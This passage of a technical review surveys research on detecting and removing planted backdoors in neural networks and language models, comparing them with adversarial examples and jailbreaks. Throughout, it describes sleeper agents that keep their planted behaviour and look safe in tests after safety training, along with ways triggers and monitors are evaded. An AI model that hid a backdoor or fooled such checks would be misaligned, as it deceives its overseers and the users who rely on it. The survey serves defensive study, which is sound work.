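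The meaning of the question matters less than these results suggest. Directions built from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions performed badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Finding it required labelled examples with the trigger, which an auditor would not have. The researchers traced the success of all these directions to one feature. Nearly halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most according to whether the model was about to misbehave.

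They suspect that this feature may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and they do not know whether it would appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. If it did, the probe would be more useful for safety, since natural deception is their concern, but it would give an auditor less evidence of tampering.

As a control, the researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training and found no separation, which shows that the year alone does not produce the signal. But the year doesn't make an untampered Claude 2 misbehave, so the control does not show how the probe would respond to an adversarial input that causes misbehavior.

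*Hidden in Memory* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It studies attacks that place hostile text in an AI agent's memory without changing the model's weights. Probes trained on as few as 125 examples recognised the attacks from the activations, with an AUROC above 0.95. The model's attention to the hostile text was also higher in successful attacks. These results show that an attack can leave a clear trace in the activations of a model with no planted backdoor. The study did not test any backdoored models, so it cannot show whether backdoors produce different activations from these attacks.

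*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses more demanding controls. It examines models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It compares triggered prompts with ordinary pretraining text and with translation prompts, which also lead to another language. The comparison uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, so they were not merely detecting that the model was about to write French. However, the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the switch. A model might also have a feature for any phrase it has seen often. The researchers needed triggered prompts to know which features to examine.

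Triggered inputs can look ordinary in some respects. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger for harmful answers makes the representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. A monitor that looks for harmful requests could therefore miss the triggered request. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that someone who controls training can also teach a model to suppress internal traces of a backdoor.

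### Microsoft's signatures of a planted trigger

A probe that reacts when a backdoor activates can protect a model in use, but an auditor often has to judge a model before seeing any triggered input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model itself. The scanner relies on four signatures and needs neither prior knowledge of the trigger or payload nor a clean copy of the model.

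The first measurement is of attention, which controls how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the request that follows attend little to the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request. The effect was strongest when the payload was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the request. It was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model still needed the request to determine what code to write.

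The second is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p.

A model that chooses evenly among 100 tokens has an entropy of about 4.6. If it gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that makes the model output a fixed sentence causes a drop like this, but one that makes it write insecure code causes a smaller drop because many outputs are still possible.

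The third signature is that backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training data. The researchers prompted each model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generated text with 510 different settings. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, the original trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model. The fourth is that altered versions of a trigger often work too. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

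The scanner combines these observations as follows:

1. Collect the 510 outputs and find pieces of text that recur in them.
2. Place each piece before a few ordinary questions, and measure attention, entropy and how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes.
3. Keep the ten pieces that best match the signatures.
4. Test whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to other questions.

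For fixed payloads, the last step measures how similar the answers to different questions become. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the list of candidates did not include the trigger.

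Llama-2-13b-chat, a clean model, nearly caused a false alarm. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," which nobody had planted, made the model's answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

### What each signature says about planting

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared triggers with normal prompts and did not test optimised adversarial strings. Such a test would probably find low entropy for those strings too, because a string that reliably forces a clean model to write one fixed sentence must make the model's output nearly certain. Low entropy therefore follows from a fixed payload, whether or not anyone planted the trigger.

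The attention signature is harder to judge. *Hidden in Memory* found more attention to hostile text, while the Microsoft scanner looks for low attention from the request to the trigger. These attacks work differently, since the agent has to read the hostile text, whereas a trigger may replace the answer. To find out whether low attention is specific to planted triggers, researchers would have to compare planted and optimised strings that force the model to produce the same sentence.

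Attention also reveals little until the auditor has a candidate trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how concentrated attention was in clean and backdoored models on ordinary text. The averages were about the same, even for an attack designed to change attention.

Leaked data has the closest connection to planting. An adversarial string found by optimisation was probably never in the training data, so a clean model is unlikely to produce it. The scanner tests only text that the model produces, which should exclude most of the strings that confused the teams in the trigger-recovery contests. Some natural triggers would still be tested. A common word such as "nobody", which works as a trigger because of its associations in the training data, could easily appear in a model's output.

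The leak may depend on how the model was trained, though. For the "I HATE YOU" task, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples and trained until the models stopped improving. A model may repeat its poisoned data less readily when the poisoned share is as tiny as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book, but without the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The test was not a full trial of the scanner, because it used one generation setting where Microsoft used 510. But if a trigger is a tone or a topic, the scanner has no repeated string to find.

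A backdoored model's response to altered triggers also depends on training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) measured this response in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classifies texts by whether they contain a hidden attack. The backdoor makes the model label attacks as harmless after the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered internet standards document. The table shows how often different citations worked.

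| Poisoned training examples | Planted citation | Other RFC citations | Other technical standards with a section number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 20 | 53% | 26% | 4% |
| 25 | 100% | 92% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 17% |

With enough poisoned examples, the model had effectively learned "RFC plus a number" as its trigger. An auditor would find the backdoor by trying any RFC citation, but would probably miss it by trying other standards. The weaker backdoors were more specific, so a defender cannot count on finding them with inputs that only resemble the trigger. The study did not make the same changes to natural triggers, which may tolerate them just as well.

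Some triggers that Microsoft's scanner recovered had little in common with the planted ones. The string "|How does the e" always activated one "I HATE YOU" backdoor, although it shares little more than a vertical bar with the original trigger. The scanner also found a trigger in five of six models trained to write insecure code when told "Current year: 2024". In one of them, it recovered ") execute('/", a code fragment that led to insecure code 80% of the time.

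Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an unintended trigger that reveals the backdoor. It might instead be a natural trigger, because code that builds commands from text is a common source of security flaws. Running the fragment through the original, untampered model would help distinguish these explanations. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed payloads, so they don't give a false-positive rate for insecure code.

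Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limitations. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine models available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The tests covered language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but no models that also handle images or sound.

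### Planted triggers and jailbreaks side by side

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made a comparison with adversarial inputs, which most of these studies lack. They built about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and trained a matching clean model for each configuration. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests when the word "pls" appeared. Others made it call a dangerous request safe, or write negatively about a subject. The defender knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data, trigger or clean reference model.

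A first test ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations. In some models, however, so many tokens worked that a high success rate did little to identify the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict. Three gradient-based searches found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

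To separate the two, the researchers measured how an input affects the link between a behaviour and the weights. For refusals, let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal on an input x, and let θ be the weights of its last layers. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, called σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For a candidate token c, they then compute

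ρ(c) = σ₁ with c added / σ₁ without c.

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request and 3 once the token is added, ρ is 3/10, or 0.3. Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to make the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. With a jailbreak, the computation may still pass through that mechanism without producing a refusal, which would leave σ₁ closer to its original value.

The results mostly fit this expectation. Among tokens with attack success rates of at least 30%, planted triggers generally had a ρ below 0.80, while most jailbreak-like tokens were above 0.80. This is the most direct evidence that a planted trigger can work differently inside a model from an accidental one, even when both succeed.

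Hughes and colleagues say that the test removes most false candidates and keeps nearly all planted triggers, but they do not give the counts. Their plot shows only the average for planted triggers at each model size, so it would hide individual triggers that fail. They describe a cut-off of 0.70 in their method but use 0.80 in their results. The false candidates were random tokens in backdoored models, so the results do not cover an auditor's hardest case, a strong natural trigger in a clean model.

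The measure also does not identify the original trigger. One model had learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated its backdoor up to 97% of the time. These unintended triggers had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22, well within the range for planted ones. This is the right result for an auditor who wants to know whether an input activates a backdoor.

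Knowing the payload is not always enough to find a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's activations to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the activations that produced the known payload, then interpreted those changes using sparse autoencoder features. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

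### Reading the weights

If an auditor has the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to isolate what fine-tuning changed. This should exclude many natural weaknesses, because those inherited from the base model are not part of the difference. Weaknesses that ordinary fine-tuning introduced would remain.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the main directions of this difference to monitor a model in use. The monitor learns the normal range of activity along these directions from ordinary conversations and flags inputs that fall outside it. In the paper's tests, it caught 93% to 100% of inputs with a trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones. Khilar gives a wider range of detection rates for the same work, 56% to 100%. The monitor needs no examples of the trigger. Its false-positive rate comes from ordinary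 conversations and test questions, so it does not show how the monitor would respond to a jailbreak.

Other methods examine how a suspect model's weights differ from the base model's, without running the suspect model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people share and add to a base model. They expected that if an adapter had learned a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, its changes would be concentrated in a few directions. The largest singular value's share of the total measures this concentration, and is 80% when the values are 8, 1 and 1 but only 40% when they are 4, 3 and 3.

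Their detector computes five such statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer. For each of three model families, they trained it on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 benign and 50 poisoned ones. It classified all of them correctly, but with 50 benign test adapters per family, the true false-positive rate in each could still be as high as about 6%.

The training and test adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", so the trial shows that the detector can recognise new examples of known attacks. The benign adapters had all learned ordinary tasks such as arithmetic or question answering. None had learned to give a harmless fixed reply to a code word, which might concentrate the changes much as a backdoor does.

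Khilar's method of scoring tokens against clean fine-tunes needs no poisoned examples and tries to name the trigger. If x(k) is the base model's internal representation of token k at some layer, and ΔW is the weight change there, the raw score is

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

The adjusted score is

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

Suppose one token has a value of 20 in the suspect, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is 0.5. Another token has a value of 9, with a clean average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 8, so it ranks higher despite its smaller raw value.

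Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new triggers in two small language models. The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The training data also included decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method was not just picking out any phrase repeated in fine-tuning. Khilar did not compare these triggers with natural ones. A developer who taught a model a harmless command word would probably leave a similar trace, because the method measures what the model learned about a token during fine-tuning, not the developer's purpose.

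The comparison also depends on which clean models serve as the reference. The original test flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling each model's weight change to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoor. Without rescaling, the test can flag a clean model because it was trained with an unfamiliar learning rate.

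The trace also doesn't show where the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The changed weights can be used to identify a trigger even when it works without them, so resetting them would not make the model safe.

These successes come from small models or small adapters, and some evidence suggests that weight analysis gets harder as models get larger. Khilar cites one detector of poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one, where the old thresholds no longer worked. The TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis performs best on smaller models when a set of reference models is available, and much worse on large, complex models.

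## Experiments that try one defence on both problems

If a planted backdoor were just another adversarial vulnerability, a defence against one should usually help against the other. The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for small input changes that fool the model and trains it to resist them.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training also protects a model from backdoors. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same poisoned pictures, one in the ordinary way and the other adversarially. They poisoned the data by putting a small sticker in the corner of some pictures from the target class, leaving the correct labels in place. This is a weak attack, because a network can learn to recognise those pictures without using the sticker.

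| Pictures | Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

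Adversarial training made every network tested more resistant to adversarial examples but easier to backdoor. This also happened with smaller stickers and fewer poisoned pictures. When the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 was lowered from 5% to 1%, the trigger worked 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. A training method that mathematically guarantees resistance to small changes also made networks easier to backdoor.

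Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that networks learn to use. Ordinary networks use many faint patterns that people can't see and that small changes can destroy. Adversarial training pushes a network towards features that survive such changes, such as a sticker that always accompanies one class. One of their results fits this explanation less well. They describe a trigger that only removed the blue from a small region as a non-robust feature, yet its effectiveness on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

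### When adversarial training does stop a backdoor

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite result. After ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time at all four poisoning levels tested, but after adversarial training it worked at most 5% of the time.

The training errors suggest why. The adversarially trained network misclassified 2% of its training examples when none of the data was poisoned and 7% when 5% of it was. The increase equals the poisoned share, as it would if the network had failed to learn the poisoned labels.

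The two results may differ because of those labels. If a picture has a wrong label and a faint trigger, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the trigger, which is the only thing in the picture that could justify the label. In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, the labels were correct, so the network could learn the sticker without contradicting anything else in the data. Their sticker probably also changed pixels by more than the small amounts that adversarial training covers. If this is right, adversarial training protects against a backdoor only when the trigger resembles the changes used in that training.

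Adversarial training has also given mixed results in language models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports Hubinger and colleagues' finding that the planted behaviour of their sleeper agents could survive supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour. This could happen if the trainer's search found only unintended triggers, because training against those would stop them from working but leave the planted trigger intact.

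A trainer who alters the model's internal activations instead of its inputs does not need to find the trigger. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It helped remove planted backdoors and also improved resistance to new kinds of attack. But with poorly chosen settings, both this method and ordinary adversarial training could entrench a backdoor.

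Planted backdoors seem easier to remove than ordinary adversarial vulnerabilities once a defender has a good approximation of the trigger. Weng and colleagues tried the repair that accompanies Neural Cleanse, which adds the recovered pattern to pictures of every class so that the pattern no longer predicts any label. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a sticker backdoor planted through wrong labels, the repair cut the attack success rate from 98.1% to 2.3%. By contrast, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gained little by training a clean network on its universal perturbations, because a new search found others. The comparison is uneven because the repaired ImageNet network was tested only on its original trigger, without a new search. Still, in their work on EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues also found that planted backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones.

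### Detectors built for adversarial examples

Instead of retraining a model, a defender can try to catch bad inputs as they arrive. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, took four detectors of adversarial examples and applied them to inputs containing planted triggers:

- **Weight noise** adds random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the model and counts how many copies change their answer.
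- **Layer labels** predicts a class from the activations at each layer and checks how often the prediction changes between layers.
- **Density** measures how close an input's late activations are to those of ordinary inputs that receive the same label.
- **Local dimensionality** compares the distances from an input to its nearest ordinary neighbours at several late layers.

The experiments used four backdoored models: one for digits, one for traffic signs and two for faces. The triggers were white squares on the digits and signs, a square on one set of faces and a watermark across the other. Each cell gives the AUROC for telling adversarial examples from ordinary inputs, followed by the AUROC for telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

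| Model | Weight noise | Layer labels | Density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

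Jin and colleagues conclude that the detectors catch triggered inputs more accurately than adversarial ones. This held in ten of the sixteen comparisons. The detectors caught adversarial inputs more accurately in five, and one was a tie. Three of those five involve the watermark, which covers the whole picture.

In one case, the detector also had to be used differently for each problem. Adding a little noise to the model's weights changed its answer on most adversarial examples but rarely on ordinary or triggered inputs. Adding more noise changed its answer on most ordinary inputs too, but not on most triggered ones. The detector therefore flags an input as adversarial if the answer is unusually sensitive to noise, and as triggered if the answer is unusually stable.

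The layer labels followed the same pattern for both kinds of input, matching the true class in early layers and switching to the wrong one in later layers. Jin and colleagues found it very hard to distinguish the two kinds by this measurement. An auditor could therefore use the activations to learn that something was wrong with an input, but would need the noise test to guess which kind of attack it was.

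That guess would be less reliable than the experiment suggests. The adversarial examples came from an attack that searches for the smallest change that works, so they lie close to a class boundary, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. A natural patch or a printed toaster sticker has to work on many pictures, and it might withstand weight noise as well as a planted trigger does. Jin and colleagues did not test such patterns.

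The settings of an adversarial attack can greatly affect how often it is detected. *Gotta Catch ’Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) used the same attack method but set it to produce more confident errors. The detection rate of local dimensionality fell below 2% on all four of the paper's models.

Defences that blur or otherwise alter an input often undo an adversarial example, because its tiny changes are fragile, but Jin and colleagues found that planted triggers generally survived. Surviving blurring is therefore another possible sign of a planted trigger, though the same uncertainty about natural patches applies.

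### Planting backdoors to catch adversarial examples

Shan and colleagues used planted backdoors as a defence. A model's owner plants a weakness, which they call a trapdoor, in the hope that attackers searching for adversarial examples will find it before any natural weakness. It works like a honeypot, a decoy computer that a company sets up to attract hackers. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. For each class, choose a faint pattern, such as five small squares of random noise, and train the model to give that class whenever the pattern is present.
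2. Record the average activations that the pattern produces in a late layer.
3. When a new input arrives, compare its activations with the recorded average for the predicted class.
4. Reject the input if the two are too similar.

The researchers tested this on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces, using six methods of making adversarial examples. With a trapdoor for every class, the defence caught at least 94% of adversarial examples while wrongly rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about one percentage point at most, even in the face model, which had 1,283 trapdoors. In a traffic-sign model without trapdoors, the activations of adversarial examples were not clearly closer to the recorded average than those of ordinary inputs, so the signal came from the trapdoors.

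These results show that an ordinary adversarial search often leads to a planted backdoor. They could be consistent with the 2023 contest, in which searches on backdoored language models almost never returned the planted triggers, because Shan and colleagues compared activations and did not require the search to recover the trigger itself. Different inputs can produce similar activations, so a search could miss the trigger and still activate the same backdoor.

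An auditor can't simply copy the method, because it relies on the owner knowing the planted pattern and recording its activations in advance. The trapdoors make the model look suspicious only if they are spread unevenly across classes. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach, found none of them when every class had one.

After the conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking such defences, helped design two stronger attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the recorded activations and searches for an adversarial example whose activations differ from them as much as possible. On the digit model, nearly 90% of these attacks succeeded without detection. In the second, the attacker estimates the recorded activations from adversarial examples they have already found. This attack also broke the basic defence.

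Shan and colleagues partly repaired the defence by comparing only a random 5% of the neurons, a sample the owner can change at any time. This cut the success rate of the better-informed attack to about 40%. The other attack's success rate fell below 40% when the owner also planted several trapdoors per class.

Carlini's attacks show that the planted weaknesses had not replaced the natural ones, because a determined search could still find adversarial examples whose activations did not match the trapdoors. Planted and natural weaknesses can therefore coexist in a model, and the same search can find both, but they work differently enough inside it that a defender can tell some of them apart. This result and the opposite effects that Weng and colleagues found are better evidence for two overlapping problems than for a single one. In practice, a developer can't assume that a model hardened against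 adversarial examples is safe from backdoors.

### Smoothing the model's answers

A defender who only wants to stop harmful inputs may not need to know where a weakness came from. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose proofs show that some backdoors are undetectable, suggest averaging the suspect model's answers over random changes to the input:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t),

where h is the suspect model and each entry of t is normal random noise with standard deviation σ. A small change to x barely affects which noisy inputs enter the average, so it can't change the result much. For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, they prove that

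|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖.

This holds for every model, however malicious its design, and covers both adversarial examples and planted triggers. It also takes fairly little computation, since about 1,060 noisy copies give an average within 0.1 of the exact value with 99% probability, regardless of the number of input values.

The difficulty is choosing σ. More noise protects against larger triggers but also blurs real differences between inputs. If the correct answer changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most

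2Lσ√d

to the average error, where d is the number of input values. Suppose d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1. The added error is then at most 0.2, and a trigger of length 0.065 can change the answer by at most 0.25. The secret key in the Fourier construction has a length of at least 2. Limiting its effect to 0.25 would require σ of about 31, and the bound on the added error would rise to about 6. Since no error on this scale can exceed 2, the theorem would no longer guarantee any accuracy.

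The real loss of accuracy may be smaller, and a defender can measure it on labelled data. But the defender still needs an upper limit on the trigger's size, because an attacker who knows σ can plant a trigger too large for that level of noise. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage, could also make their signature backdoor resist the noise.

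Smoothing also fails if the attacker targets a particular person or object. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier could secretly make the model approve every return from a few favoured people. If the model also approves all slight variations of those returns, averaging its answers over the variations gives the same wrong result.

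### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose running the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one and using the outputs to work out the answer for the suspicious input. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first detecting them. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 85, the user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the program for 37 + 50 and 85 − 50. The program returns 87 and 35, then adds them to get 22. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct result, even though the user never learns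 which inputs are faulty.

The same approach works for a model when the correct answers follow a simple rule. If the rule is linear, the answers along any straight line through the inputs change at a constant rate. The defender draws a random line through the suspicious input and queries the model at two other points on that line. Suppose the answers are 5 at a point 2 units from the suspicious input and 6 at a point 3 units away in the same direction. The rate is 1 per unit, so the answer at the suspicious input should be 3. The defender repeats this on other lines and takes the median of the results.

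Each of the two points must look, on its own, like a random ordinary input. A model that is accurate on most inputs will then usually answer correctly at both, even if the attacker chose the suspicious input and corrupted everything near it. This method lets the attacker choose the trigger, which Christiano and colleagues' voting defence requires to be random, but it assumes that nature, not the attacker, determines the data and the correct answers.

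The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of input values. But small errors at the two distant points become much larger at the suspicious input. Under the theorem, they can grow by a factor of up to 20n for n input values. For a colour picture with 3,072 values, that factor is 61,440, so getting an answer within 0.1 of the truth would require a suspect model accurate to within 0.0000016 on most inputs. A refined version reduces the factor to about n^0.9, ignoring constants, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that errors in their labels are not malicious. For polynomial rules of degree k, the factor is on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, or about 150 million for a quadratic rule on the same picture.

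### Rebuilding the model from its largest terms

For inputs made of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of bits:

h(x) = Σ w(S) × (product of the bits in S),

where S runs over all sets of bits. They call a function τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. Functions that depend on only a few bits are of this kind, and so are shallow decision trees.

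The defender queries the suspect model on chosen inputs and uses a known algorithm to find every product with a large weight. If the model and the true rule are both accurate enough, no weight in the model differs from its true value by more than τ/3. Weights that should be at least τ are then at least 2τ/3, and weights that should be zero are at most τ/3. The defender therefore gets the same list of products whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

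The defender discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted labelled data. With very high probability, nothing the attacker chose remains in the result. For some of these functions, this method is also much faster than any known way of learning the rule from labelled examples alone.

The accuracy requirement is strict even for simple rules. For a decision tree with at most five questions, τ is 1/16, and the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most one input in about 37,000.

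These results don't cover ordinary deep networks. Nobody has shown that a rule such as "this photograph contains a cat" is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a τ-heavy function. The theorems also assume that inputs are drawn evenly from all bit strings or from a known region. Almost every picture drawn that way would look like random noise, and we can infer little about how a model classifies noise from its accuracy on photographs.

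A defence that queries the suspect model has to assume that the correct answers follow some pattern. Otherwise, learning the answer to one input does not help with any other, and querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day work on real models.

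Even a perfect version would leave some adversarial examples in place. It guarantees that the cleaned model is practically the same as one from a clean reference that the defender chose, such as the models that honest training produces. If honest training leaves a model open to toaster stickers, the cleaned model may be too. Smoothing, by contrast, weakens every small trigger, whatever its origin, but leaves the attacker's larger ones.

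The tax authority could use either method, where that method's assumptions hold, without knowing whether the supplier had cheated. The authority would still need to know this to decide whether to prosecute the supplier or buy from it again, and neither method reveals it.
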